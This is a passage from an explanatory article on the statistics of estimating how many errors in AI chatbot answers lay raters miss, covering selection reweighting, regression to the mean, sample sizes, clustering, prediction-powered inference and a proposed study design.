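With AI answers, the second assumption can fail in a way that hides missed errors. Suppose the gallstone advice is one of the examples. A surgeon gives it two stars, and gives two stars to another answer with an equally obscure mistake. A patient misses both mistakes and gives each answer four stars. After rescoring, both raters place the second answer level with the example, so the gap between their ratings disappears. The examples therefore need flaws that anyone can see, or a note explaining the flaw. A team could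 then count an answer as accepted if a rater scores it above an example with a stated, serious mistake, which is less arbitrary than setting the cutoff at four stars.

### Answers chosen because they looked wrong

Researchers often send only suspicious answers for careful review, since most of the others are fine. The error rate among the reviewed answers will be much higher than the overall rate. In Cecil and Freedman's study of medical answers, experts found errors in 83% of the disputed sections, but those errors affected only 32% of all sections with factual claims.

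A team can undo this selection if it decides in advance how likely each answer is to get a careful check. Each missed error it finds then counts as 1 divided by that probability. Here is an invented example with 10,000 answers, in which the team checks a random half of the disputed answers and a random twentieth of the rest:

| | Answers | Checked | Missed errors found | Weight | Estimated missed errors |
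| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disputed | 800 | 400 | 200 | 2 | 400 |
| Undisputed | 9,200 | 460 | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 10,000 | 860 | 204 | | 480 |

The raw share among the checked answers is 24%, and the weighted estimate is 4.8%.

The estimate is sensitive to chance because the second row contains so few errors. The team could easily have found one or ten there instead of four, which would have changed the estimate to 4.2% or 6.0%. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show how severe this problem can be in cancer screening, where patients with a suspicious scan are much more likely to have a biopsy. In their hypothetical example, the scan seems to detect 91% of cancers when only patients who had a biopsy are counted, but 57% after reweighting. The 57% depends on five cancers found in patients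 with normal scans. With two, it would be 77%, and with one, 87%. They also calculate that a published sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test would have dropped to 70% if the study had found a single missed case.

Selection also distorts scores through regression to the mean. As *Regression to the mean* (2005) explains, unusually high or low measurements tend to be followed by ones closer to the average, and the effect is stronger when measurements are noisy. If r is the correlation between two raters who use the scale in the same way, then on average:

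second rating = average + r × (first rating − average)

If physicians' ratings average 4.5 stars and the correlation between two physicians' ratings is 0.3, answers that one physician gave two stars will get about 3.75 on average from another. Lay raters as perceptive as the second physician would also give 3.75. A study that selected these answers for their low scores and then compared lay ratings with those same scores would report a gap of 1.75 stars unrelated to expertise. The study should select answers using one set of expert ratings and compare lay ratings with a fresh set.

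### How many answers a study needs

To estimate a share p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a study needs about this many independent answers:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For a missed-error share of 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 456.

Ratings that share a rater or a question aren't independent, because a rater's strictness affects all their ratings and a confusing question affects everyone who rates its answer. Armbruster and colleagues had about 2,000 patient ratings, but they covered only 100 GPT-4 answers. Adding more patients would have given a better estimate of what patients think of those 100 answers, but little information about others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the margin of error on a reading test tripled after accounting for many questions being about the same passage.

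*GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing models' cultural values, gives the standard adjustment, known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (cluster size − 1)

Here ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. If each lay rater judges ten different answers and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the study needs about 867 answers instead of 456, which takes 87 lay raters. Recruiting far fewer raters and giving each more answers would raise the design effect. *GYROval* also cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters for the standard corrections to work.

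Experts are harder to recruit, so each will usually judge more answers. If ten experts divide the 867 answers between them, even a correlation of 0.02 between ratings from the same expert gives a design effect of about 2.7. Studies therefore have to account for differences between both raters and questions. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) does this with mixed-effects models, which estimate both kinds of variation and let researchers simulate a study before running it.

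The miss rate is much harder to estimate precisely. If the model's error rate is 5%, a sample of 456 answers contains only about 23 wrong ones. If lay raters accept about half of those, the missed-error share is about 2.5%, which the study can estimate to within 1.4 points. But the miss rate is uncertain by about 20 points in either direction, so lay raters could be missing a third of the errors or two-thirds. Narrowing that to 10 points would take about 96 wrong answers, which means checking roughly 1,900 answers before any allowance for clustering. Checking a larger share of the suspicious answers and reweighting the results can reduce the work.

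The usual formula for the margin of error is also unreliable in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that the formula's intervals were too narrow. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. The problem is worst when a study finds no missed errors. If 100 answers contain none, the formula gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that the true rate is known to be zero. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0% to 3.7% in this case.

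Miller recommends comparing two models on the same questions. If their results on each question have a correlation of 0.5 and equal variance, this halves the number of questions needed. The reduction will be smaller if the models make different mistakes, which is likely when errors are rare.

### Other questions, readers and models

An estimate that is precise for one set of questions can be wrong for another. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Estimates of the second are less certain because they also depend on which questions were included in the set. According to NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work, two models can differ significantly on the first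 measure but not on the second.

The overall missed-error share also depends on the mix of topics. If the share is 2% for questions about diet and 10% for questions about drug doses, a website with 90% diet questions and 10% dose questions would have an overall share of 2.8%. With 20% diet questions and 80% dose questions, it would be 8.4%. A team that knows the share for each topic can recalculate the overall share for a new mix, as long as the questions within each topic are similar.

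Lay raters' attitudes to AI may also affect how many errors they miss. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked tables of emissions data that an AI had filled in. Those with a favourable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected, and those with a negative view wrongly changed more of the correct entries. More than half of the participants didn't complete the survey about their attitudes, so the pattern may not hold for everyone. Still, a miss rate measured among AI enthusiasts could be too high for the general public.

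A new model needs a new study, even if the topics and readers stay the same, because it may make different kinds of errors and present them differently.

### A few expert checks and many cheap ones

Prediction-powered inference reduces the cost of repeating a study. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* as a way to combine a machine-learning system's predictions with a smaller set of real data, without assuming anything about how the system works. The λ-weighted adjustment in the previous section is an example of this method. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the basic version for model judges, in which λ is 1.

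For example, lay raters and a model judge rate 10,000 answers, and in 9% of cases the lay rater accepts an answer that the judge rejects. In a separate random sample of 500 answers, this happens 40 times, or 8%. Experts then check all 500. They confirm that 20 of the 40 are errors and find five more that both the lay rater and the judge accepted, so lay raters missed errors in 25 of the 500 answers, or 5%. The 8% figure is therefore 3 percentage points too high, and subtracting 3 points from 9% gives an estimate of 6% for the 10,000 answers.

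| Method | Estimate | Margin (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert sample alone | 5.0% | ±1.9 |
| Full adjustment (λ = 1) | 6.0% | ±2.0 |
| Half adjustment (λ = 0.5) | 5.5% | ±1.5 |

The full adjustment is slightly worse than ignoring the judge's ratings, because half of the judge's objections were mistaken. The half adjustment is as precise as about 770 expert checks alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge's ratings are biased, and that with a suitable λ it is never less precise than the expert sample alone.

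Researchers have begun using prediction-powered inference to evaluate AI. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) combines a small set of human labels with many labels from a model judge to score ranked results, and reports tests on a public benchmark and a live product. *LUCID* (2026) uses the method to judge whether the steps in a model's reasoning are sound.

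The experts still have to be right, or the team has to correct for their mistakes. The checked answers have to be a random sample, or one with known selection probabilities. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) uses known selection probabilities to collect more expert labels where cheap predictions are least certain, then reweights them.

### Specification of a sound study

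A study of missed errors in, say, a health chatbot could follow this plan:

| Part | What to do |
| --- | --- |
| Sampling | Draw real users' questions at random and collect one answer to each. Aim for about 900 answers for the missed-error share, and at least 100 wrong ones for the miss rate. Give every answer a known chance of a careful check. |
| Blinding | Hide the source of the answers and other people's verdicts, and randomise the order. To measure deference, tell a random half of the lay raters that an AI wrote the answers. |
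| Wording | Ask both groups whether the answer is correct and whether following it could cause harm. Ask separately whether it is helpful. |
| Raters | Recruit about 90 lay raters from the model's likely users, with ten answers each, and as many experts as the budget allows. Have a separate panel of experts set the reference standard. |
| Checking time | Give lay raters and experts the same time and sources, or vary both at random within each group. Give the reference panel sources and no time limit. |
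| Analysis | Fix the cut-offs and the rule for combining verdicts beforehand. Publish all four cells and each rater's verdicts. Weight for selection, and allow for shared raters and questions in the margins of error. |

Experts and lay raters need different preparation. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three raters separately scored the same five recordings, then met to discuss their disagreements before the main task. This would suit experts, who need a shared idea of what counts as an error. Lay raters should instead practise with the form without feedback on their verdicts, because such a meeting would teach them to notice errors that ordinary readers miss.

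*ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) suggests screening out careless raters with attention checks and unqualified ones with an exam that has known answers. Experts and lay raters should both take the attention checks, but only experts should have to pass the exam. Rejecting lay raters who overlook errors would leave a group that is harder to fool than the public, which probably happened in Wen and colleagues' experiment.
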